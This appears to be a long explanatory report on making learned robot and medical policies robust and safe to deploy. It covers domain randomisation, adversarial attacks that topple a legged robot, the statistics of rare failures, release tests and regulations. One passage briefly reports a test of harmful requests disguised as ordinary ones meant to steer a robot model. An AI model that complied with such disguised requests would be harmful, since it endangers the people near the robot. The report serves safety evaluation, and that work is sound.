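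Delay matters because a fall speeds up. A tipping robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and if its weight sits half a metre above the ground, its tilt grows by about 55% in a tenth of a second. A correction delayed by a tenth of a second therefore has to be correspondingly stronger.

Better measurements can shrink the gap but can't close it permanently. Tanabe and colleagues point out that even a simulator that matched the robot exactly would stop matching it as the robot aged or somebody replaced a part. Robots from the same production line also differ slightly, and those differences were enough to spoil the timing of the Atari-playing robots described earlier.

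### Training on many simulated robots at once

The standard remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy on many versions of the simulator:

1. Engineers list the physical properties they are unsure of and choose a range for each. Friction might run from 0.3 to 1.0, and sensor delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds.
2. Before each simulated run, the computer draws a random value for every property from its range.
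3. The policy controls the simulated robot without receiving these values.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward.
5. The computer draws new values, and the process repeats until training ends.

The policy's input doesn't identify which version it is controlling, so it has to learn movements that work on most of them. Training maximises the average return across all the versions, not the return in the worst one, so its objective is the simplest of the soft-robust objectives described earlier.

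Suppose 5% of the draws produce a slippery floor. A fast gait scores 0 on slippery floors, where the robot falls, and 100 on all others. A careful gait scores 90 everywhere. The fast gait averages 95, so domain randomisation selects it, but a robot using it in a wet kitchen would fall on every trip. If the engineers drew slippery floors 15% of the time, the fast gait would average 85 and the careful one would be selected. The choice depends on how often they draw slippery floors, which may have little to do with how common such floors are where the robot will work.

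OpenAI's robot hand, which turned the faces of a Rubik's cube in 2019, is the best-known early success of this method. Its training program automatically widened the ranges whenever the policy performed well enough. Conventional software worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy moved the fingers. OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the time on the hardest, which needed 26. A 60% success rate over 15 turns corresponds to about 97% per turn, so a policy can be reliable at each step and still often fail to finish a long task.

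### Training against an opponent

In *adversarial training*, a second program searches for the forces or physical properties that make the policy perform worst, instead of choosing them at random. The policy learns to cope with the conditions this program finds.

Tanabe and colleagues compared domain randomisation with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), an adversarial method from 2017, and with their own worst-case search, described earlier. They trained ten policies per method on each of 19 simulated tasks. Three of the tasks show how much the results varied:

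| Task | Measure | Domain randomisation | RARL | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, pole mass varied | Worst case | 318 | 153 | 822 |
| | Average | 932 | 421 | 966 |
| Four-legged robot, two properties varied | Worst case | 1,640 | −1,770 | 4,130 |
| | Average | 6,320 | −1,000 | 5,440 |
| Running robot, narrow range | Worst case | 6,760 | −520 | 5,270 |
| | Average | 8,110 | −420 | 6,000 |

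The figures are total rewards per run, and "worst case" means the physical setting with the lowest reward. Of the 19 tasks, the worst-case search had the higher worst-case reward in 13, and domain randomisation had the higher average reward in 13. Domain randomisation did better on both measures when the range of settings was narrow. When the settings are similar, a policy that does well on average also does well at the extremes of the range, and the average is easier to optimise.

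RARL's worst-case performance was below domain randomisation's in 18 tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because RARL used an older learning algorithm, but Tanabe and colleagues' search also beat RARL on most tasks when it used the same algorithm. They attribute RARL's weaker results to training the policy and the opponent in turns. Suppose each chooses a number, and the policy's best choice is always twice the opponent's number, while the opponent's best choice is always minus twice the policy's. They would be in balance at zero. But if the opponent starts at 1, the policy moves to 2, the opponent to −4, the policy to −8 and so on, further from balance each time.

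Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, also found no reliable advantage for adversarial training. On a simulated cart with a pole, the adversarial method RARL did best under random motor noise, but ordinary proximal policy optimisation coped better overall with sudden, lasting disturbances. The scores could mislead, because one method sometimes scored higher by failing sooner and so having a shorter run.

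Engineers can also concentrate training on difficult cases without an opponent. In *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025) started simulated runs at the edge of the region where a simplified physical model predicts that a controller can keep the pole safe. Only one of 170 training runs then broke the safety limits, compared with 154 of 170 when the runs started at random. Much of that difference may come from where the random runs started, which was anywhere in a four-dimensional box around the safe region. The region fills at most 31% of such a box, so most random runs began outside it, and some may have been impossible to save.

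### Making a sure-footed robot fall

An opponent can test a finished policy as well as help train a new one. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to search for disturbances that would topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

The first experiment, in simulation, used a simple controller that walked the robot forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. Four standard tests pushed the robot's body with up to 100 N along each axis. One applied a constant push, two changed the push every two seconds, and one delivered a brief blow. In 1,000 trials the robot never fell. The learned opponent used forces within the same limits and made it fall every time.

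The 1,000 trials had shown only that random pushes seldom topple the robot. The opponent used the robot's movements to time its pushes for the most harm, and random pushes are very unlikely to produce such a sequence.

People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to use joysticks to push the simulated robot and interfere with its steering. Each had five minutes, and three made the robot fall. Those three took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, while an opponent with similarly limited information and reaction speed needed 1.4 seconds.

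When Shi and colleagues rewarded the opponent only for lowering the walking policy's reward, it never caused a fall. Most of the walking reward came from details such as keeping to the requested speed, so the opponent learned to make the robot walk badly. The researchers had to reward it directly for falls, with smaller bonuses for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. Similarly, a robust policy that guards against the lowest reward can fail to prevent injury if the reward gives injury too little weight.

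The second controller was much harder to topple. It could sense the terrain ahead, and it had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The opponent could change three things, each within narrow limits and only gradually:

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| Steering commands | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, and about 29° per second in turning |
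| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° |
| Force on each foot | 15 N along each axis, about the weight of 1.5 kg |

No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. Testing each kind separately would therefore not have revealed that the controller fails when they are combined.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on the physical robot, using only steering commands and orientation errors. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test just before it hit the ground. With errors of up to 2°, it stayed up. Both results matched the simulator's. The 3° limit was realistic, since the robot's orientation estimates were off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor, and such errors usually grow on rough or slippery ground.

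The attack does not measure how often the robot would fall in ordinary use. Natural errors don't arrive in the most damaging order, and this controller had rarely failed in the field. A conventional controller, which plans its steps from equations of motion, also fell in simulation under the same kind of attack, so the weakness is not limited to learned policies.

### What retraining changed

Shi and colleagues trained the contest-winning controller further, replacing the random disturbances with the opponent's attacks in 5% of the simulated runs. They kept the share small because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious.

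They then trained new opponents against the improved controller. None could topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the physical robot stayed upright while an operator added further disturbances. The robot also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance under the original controller. On four kinds of simulated terrain, the average error in walking speed changed by less than 0.01 m/s, so the extra protection barely affected performance in these tests.

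But a failed search shows only that one kind of opponent found no weakness. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the simple controller without sideways pushes. The first opponent toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, it resisted those pushes, but a second opponent toppled it by pushing it to the right. The controller resisted pushes in both directions only after a second round of retraining.

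The search also left some hazards untested. The opponent never altered the 208 terrain measurements used by the contest-winning controller, and for safety the researchers attacked the physical robot only on flat ground. In simulation, one opponent steered the robot to the edge of some stairs before making it fall.

### Robots at the end of 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as the company's most capable model of this kind. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. *DeepMind发布Gemini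 Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a success rate of 96% and says the company did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the task took.

The missing number of attempts greatly affects how uncertain the failure rate is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 20%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 3% to 5%.

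Success rates were lower on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. Progress is fast, but a good result on one task is a poor guide to performance on a similar one. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

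These figures do not directly measure the sim-to-real gap, because many manipulation skills now come from human demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a robotics expert explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns to imitate the recordings. Such data contain real friction and motor lag, but they may contain few accidents, so a model can lack examples of how to recover when something goes wrong.

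General-purpose language models can also operate robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, the models had five practice runs, then faced ten new scenes with the notes and code they had kept. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 runs. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but in only 31 of 70 runs of the other seven tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine. Practice and testing both took place in simulation, so results on a physical robot could be worse.

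Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Even if a supervising model made sensible decisions, the robot could still fall if its walking controller had a weakness like the one in ANYmal's.

### What a 4% failure rate means

If the 96% applied to each action separately, a robot would have an even chance of completing 17 actions in a row, and it would fill a container of ten brackets without a mistake about two-thirds of the time. At one action every 30 seconds, it would attempt about 1,000 actions in an eight-hour factory shift and fail at about 40 of them.

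Those failures may not be evenly spread. The robot might work for days without a mistake, then fail all afternoon because a new batch of brackets reflects light differently and interferes with the cameras.

The consequences of a robot's failures matter more than their number. Suppose one robot fails in 4% of its actions, but all it does is drop a bracket, which takes a worker a minute to pick up. That adds up to 40 minutes of work per 1,000 actions. A second robot fails in only 0.1% of its actions, but in one failure out of ten its arm hits and injures somebody. A ranking by success rate would put the second robot first, even though it injures a person about once every 10,000 actions, or once every ten shifts.

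Even in a simple sorting job, some failures are worse than others. A dropped bracket is obvious and easy to replace, but a bracket in the wrong container could end up in a car if nobody notices. A fence or a safety filter can make the worst failures rarer without raising the success rate.

A robot can also do harm by successfully carrying out a dangerous task that somebody persuades it to do. Google DeepMind has released a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The 99.5% result does not apply to the model that moved the robot's arms in the Mercedes-Benz trial.

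Accident counts are a poor guide to how often learned policies injure people. Cao and colleagues cite nearly 224 crashes that the US road-safety regulator linked to self-driving and driver-assistance systems over nine months. That total combines self-driving cars with cars that only assist a driver, and some of the crashes may have had other causes. An injury rate for learned policies cannot be calculated from this count without knowing the distance driven and the part a learned policy played in each crash.

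## Deciding whether a learned policy is safe enough to deploy

Suppose a learned policy has driven a delivery robot through 300 test runs without an accident. Accidents are probably rare, but how rare the developer can conclude they are depends on the number of runs and how similar they were.

### What a clean record shows

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

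(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% requires 3,000 such runs.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. If none of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest, the true rate could still be 3%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) note that after n patients without a severe reaction, three reactions among the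 next n are quite possible. If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of three or more is about one in eight.

The rule ignores anything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that deliberately pessimistic limits can backfire. The insulin trial, with no severe hypoglycaemia in 16 patients, gives an upper limit of 17% on the risk. If very similar programs had caused two severe episodes in 200 earlier patients, the pooled rate would be 2 in 216, or just under 1%, and a hospital that planned for 17% might reject a policy safer than its current care. But the developer has to show that the earlier programs are similar, which is hard for a policy that departs from what doctors usually do.

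Repeated testing can also produce a clean record by luck. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The same problem arises when engineers retrain a policy after each failure and test it again until it passes.

### When 300 runs count as three

The rule of three requires independent runs. If a drought would ruin every field at once, then 300 fields tested in three seasons provide only three independent trials of how the policy copes with drought. For such small numbers the approximation 3/n is too crude, but the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

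| The 300 clean runs | What failures depend on | Independent trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated runs | Chance in each run | 300 | 1% of runs |
| 30 runs on each of ten robots | The parts in each robot | 10 | 26% of robots |
| 100 fields in each of three seasons | The season's weather | 3 | 63% of seasons |
| 300 patients in one hospital | The hospital's equipment and staffing | 1 | 95% of hospitals |

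Most failures fall between these extremes, depending partly on shared conditions and partly on chance. The number of independent trials also depends on the hazard. Testing ten robots of the same model provides ten trials for worn gears but only one for a design flaw, because they share the design.

### Finding failures with fewer runs

Engineers can save runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use. They then correct for this with importance sampling, the same weighting that researchers apply to patient records:

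failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is how common the condition is in real use divided by how common it is in the tests.

Suppose that 1% of a robot's trips cross a wet floor, where it falls 10% of the time, and that it never falls on a dry one. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%. Estimating this rate with a typical error of a fifth of its value takes about 25,000 ordinary test trips. If half the test trips cross a wet floor, each fall is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and about 475 trips are enough.

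But the saving applies only to the hazard the engineers chose. Only about 238 of those trips were on dry floors, so the true failure rate on dry floors could be as high as 1.3%, more than ten times the estimated total. The estimate also depends on knowing how common wet floors are. If 3% of trips cross a wet floor, the true failure rate is three times the estimate.

A search program like the one that made ANYmal fall can also reduce the number of test runs needed. A single failure it finds may be reason enough to repair or reject the policy, but the search does not measure how often that failure would occur in use or rule out other failures.

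### Releasing a policy only when it is better

A policy that rarely fails may still be worse than the current one. In *high-confidence policy improvement*, the developer replaces the current policy only if a lower bound on the new policy's value exceeds the current policy's value. The developer uses one part of the data to choose the new policy and a separate part to calculate the bound.

For example, suppose 80% of patients recover under current treatment and an estimated 83% would recover under the new policy. With a one-sided 95% limit, the test is

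0.83 − 1.645 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / n) > 0.80

With 400 patients, the lower limit is 79.9%, so the hospital keeps its current treatment. With 500, it is 80.2%, so the new policy passes. This formula assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality is stricter and holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, but it requires about 1,660 patients. If the data come from doctors who seldom chose the policy's treatment, so that importance weights reach 5, the same guarantee requires about 41,600 patients.

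Zhao describes such methods as formal starting points whose guarantees depend on the chosen state, cost and model of uncertainty. The limit covers sampling error but not hidden reasons for the doctors' choices. It also concerns an average, so a hospital should set a separate limit on severe harm. A 5% chance of error applies to each test, so if a developer submits a new candidate every month and none is an improvement, the chance of releasing at least one within 14 months can exceed one half.

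### DEPLOY-RL: release, reject or fall back

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine a search for failures with a statistical rule for deciding whether to release a policy. They tested the method in simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant.

The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that specifies the range of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% in the experiments) and the fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful, with problems such as noisy sensors or delayed controls.

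Each simulated run is scored as 1 minus a weighted sum of how often the policy broke its limits, how bad its worst outcomes were, and how long it took to recover. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, so it can pass even if the policy sometimes broke its limits.

The method then decides where to test. After 50 initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score in untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. The next run goes to the condition with the highest priority:

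priority = −|predicted score − 0.8| + β × uncertainty + γ × importance

The first term favours conditions near the boundary between passing and failing. Importance is higher for conditions that are more common under the contract. During the search, γ rises from 0.5 to 2, which shifts testing from broad exploration towards the conditions that matter most for the decision.

A neural network uses the search results to predict the policy's risk. The researchers check the network against 500 other policies whose failure rates they have measured in fresh simulations, and derive a safety margin from its errors. If the margin is 2 percentage points, the rule works as follows:

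- With a predicted risk of 2%, the upper limit is 4%, so the operator releases the policy.
- With a predicted risk of 4%, the upper limit is 6%, so the method abstains and the fallback controller runs the plant.
- With a predicted risk of 7%, the prediction alone exceeds 5%, so the operator rejects the policy.

The rule guarantees that a policy has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and released. This holds on average over policies drawn from the same pool as the 500, under the conditions in the contract. The 10% is a share of all policies considered, not of those released, so if the rule released 20 out of 100 policies, 10 of those 20 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

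The measured results were much better than that:

| Method | Released policies that were unsafe | Policies with a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no release test | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| Robust conventional controller | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Best competing release test | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

The option to abstain mattered most. Without it, 16.4% of released policies were unsafe. The search took about 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 for the closest alternative and 280 to 320 for the others. The fallback was a stricter version of the robust controller in the table, so it is not automatically safe.

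The results depended heavily on how closely the contract matched actual conditions. A 10% mismatch raised the share of unsafe releases to 7.2%, and a 30% mismatch raised it to 19.4%. Continual recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies only to the simulator, and they say the method should not replace certification in fields such as aviation or medical devices. The method's search also becomes impractical beyond five to ten kinds of stress, and a patient can differ from the average in many more ways.

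### Six rungs of evidence in healthcare

No single test covers everything that can go wrong between a hospital's records and its wards. Zhao therefore arranges the evidence for a medical policy as a ladder:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the decision problem match real care? | Doctors and others affected review the states, actions and reward |
| 2. Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for rare treatments, hidden reasons and missing data |
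| 3. Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, other rewards and worst cases |
| 5. Prospective study | Does the policy help in actual use? | Silent trials, randomised trials and controlled release |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, re-evaluation and rules for withdrawal |

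A higher rung does not make up for a missing lower one. The sepsis policies that paired treatments with measurements taken afterwards were flawed on the first two rungs, and a larger test set or a more precise estimate would not have fixed that. Nearly all the studies Frost and colleagues reviewed stopped before the fifth rung.

Zhao wants each study to state the highest rung it reached. This would help readers tell a simulation from a clinical result. But the ladder comes from a narrative review, and nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients. The ladder also sets no pass mark, so a hospital still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before moving up.

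### From a silent trial to wider use

In a *silent trial*, the program receives live patient data and records its recommendations, but the staff treating the patients don't see them. The trial can reveal that laboratory results arrive too late, that measurements are missing, or that the program recommends doses no doctor would accept. It cannot show whether following the recommendations would help patients. It also doesn't expose the program to the situations its own treatments would create, because the doctors still choose the treatments.

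After a silent trial, the hospital can show the advice to doctors, who decide whether to follow it, starting with a few patients. The hospital can use the rule of three to pace the expansion. If n patients have had no severe harm, the plausible rate of severe harm is at most 3/n, so treating another n patients should lead to at most about three cases on average. If the next stage is ten times as large, that limit rises to 30. A hospital that doubles the total at each stage can grow from 30 patients to 3,840 in seven steps while keeping the limit at three, provided that the patients are independent and none is severely harmed.

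Letting doctors override the program adds protection, but the results then reflect the combined performance of the doctors and the program, as in the insulin trials. Zhao warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and of alert fatigue. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and a doctor reviews 50 a day, the doctor will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days, after nearly a thousand safe ones.

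Analysts also have to decide how to count cases in which a doctor rejected the program's advice. Leaving them all out removes many of the program's worst recommendations and makes it look safer than it is.

Zhao recommends monitoring the program's choices, patient outcomes by subgroup, overrides and data quality after launch. A marked change should lead to a review, a new study or a return to the earlier treatment. Before launch, hospitals should decide which changes will trigger these responses, so that the need to explain a bad result doesn't influence the decision.

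Tracking outcomes alone can be slow to reveal a rise in risk. Suppose severe harm normally affects one patient in 1,000, and the hospital suspends the program if four or more of the next 1,000 suffer it. This rule has a false-alarm rate of about 2%, but if the true risk triples, it has only a 35% chance of suspending the program within those 1,000 patients. Tracking how often doctors reject recommendations can give an earlier warning, though it won't catch errors that doctors also miss. If they normally reject 10%, a trigger at 17 rejections in 100 has the same false-alarm rate and an 81% chance of detecting a rise to 20%.

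### What carries over to farms and robots

Most of the ladder applies outside medicine. A policy that advises farmers or controls a robot also needs a suitable reward, data that cover its actions, stress tests and monitoring after release. The fields differ in how easy each kind of evidence is to obtain.

A fertiliser program can run silently for a season while an agronomist compares its advice with the farmer's decisions. The farmer usually has days to reject a bad recommendation, so override works well. Staged release can start with a strip of one field, but the developer needs several different seasons to learn how the policy handles different weather. Withdrawing the policy is easy in principle, but a farmer who discovers in August that the crop received too little nitrogen in May can't undo the shortfall.

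Engineers can test robots much faster, for example by repeating a fall on a padded floor or dropping the same box a thousand times. A silent trial is less informative, because once the policy would have moved differently, the camera no longer shows what the policy would have seen. Human override is also weaker, because a robot moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in the half-second a person might need to press a stop button. The robot therefore needs its own safety filter.

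Evidence that a policy is safe in one setting may not hold in another. Zhao gives the example of a treatment policy that works in one hospital but fails in another with different staffing or record-keeping. A farming policy could fail in the same way on a new soil, as could a robot's policy with a new type of gripper.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get future changes approved in advance by submitting a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker then doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan covers.

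The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that a change to an approved device under such a plan avoids a supplementary application only if the device remains safe and effective. It also says that the 2025 recommendations are not binding. Healthcare Dive adds that changes must stay within the device's intended use. A plan might therefore allow an insulin program for type 2 diabetes to be retrained monthly, with a test like the lower limit above, but not extended to type 1. Evidence about possible failures belongs mainly in the plan's testing methods and impact assessment.

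The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires developers to assess the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The requirements generally apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly.

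The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The high-risk duties would probably not apply to a program that only recommends fertiliser doses, even though a family could lose its harvest by following a bad recommendation.

Robots and many farm machines come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must assess the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and from any hazards they can foresee in a machine's intended learning after sale. They must estimate the severity and probability of injury, so they face the same problem of judging rare failures from limited tests.

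Several requirements resemble the safeguards described earlier. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it may not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. Reasonably foreseeable human error must not lead to a dangerous situation. An emergency stop may back up other protection but not replace it. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a remote supervisor, the supervisor can stop it, start it or move it to safety, and the machine must not operate when the supervision function is off.

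Makers of pesticide sprayers must also assess accidental exposure of the environment and test how accurately the machine applies the chemical. These tests cover where the pesticide lands but not whether the policy was right to spray. Tractors fall under other rules, but machinery mounted on them does not.

Authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of a machine that turns out to be dangerous, even if it meets all the safety requirements. The specific AI duties for machinery are still to come. The 2026 amendment removed them from the AI Act's direct scope and requires the European Commission to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

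### The cost of waiting

Testing a new policy delays its benefits. If a sepsis policy would lower the death rate from 20% to 18%, a hospital network with 12,000 sepsis patients a year would have 240 more deaths for each year it waits. A better irrigation policy could save crops in a drought that occurs while its developers are still collecting data. Critics of long trials can also fairly point out that current practice has its own failures and was never required to complete 300 runs without one.

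But the policy saves those 240 lives only if it works. Past records cannot show whether it does when random doses of sepsis drugs score better in evaluations on them than the doctors' own treatment. If the policy instead raises the death rate to 22%, releasing it would cause 240 more deaths a year.

Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and the network can either adopt the policy for ten years or first spend a year giving it to a randomly chosen half of its patients. A trial of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it exists, and would almost never favour the harmful version. The expected number of lives saved over ten years, compared with never using the policy, is:

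| Chance that the policy is better | Adopt it now | Run the trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −960 | +470 |
| 50% | 0 | +864 |
| 90% | +1,920 | +1,651 |

Adopting the policy immediately is the better choice only if the network is already more than about 80% sure the policy is an improvement. Even then, adopting it everywhere removes the comparison group that could reveal a mistake. But if the policy is better, running the trial means that about 120 deaths it would have prevented will occur that year among the half of patients who don't receive it.

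Less evidence is needed when mistakes are minor and reversible. A farmer who can inspect an irrigation schedule and try it on one strip has little reason to wait for decades of evidence. Zhao argues that the required evidence should rise with how immediate and irreversible an action is. By that standard, a program that suggests when to water can start with a few willing farmers, while one that sets vasopressor doses without a doctor's approval should first pass a randomised trial.
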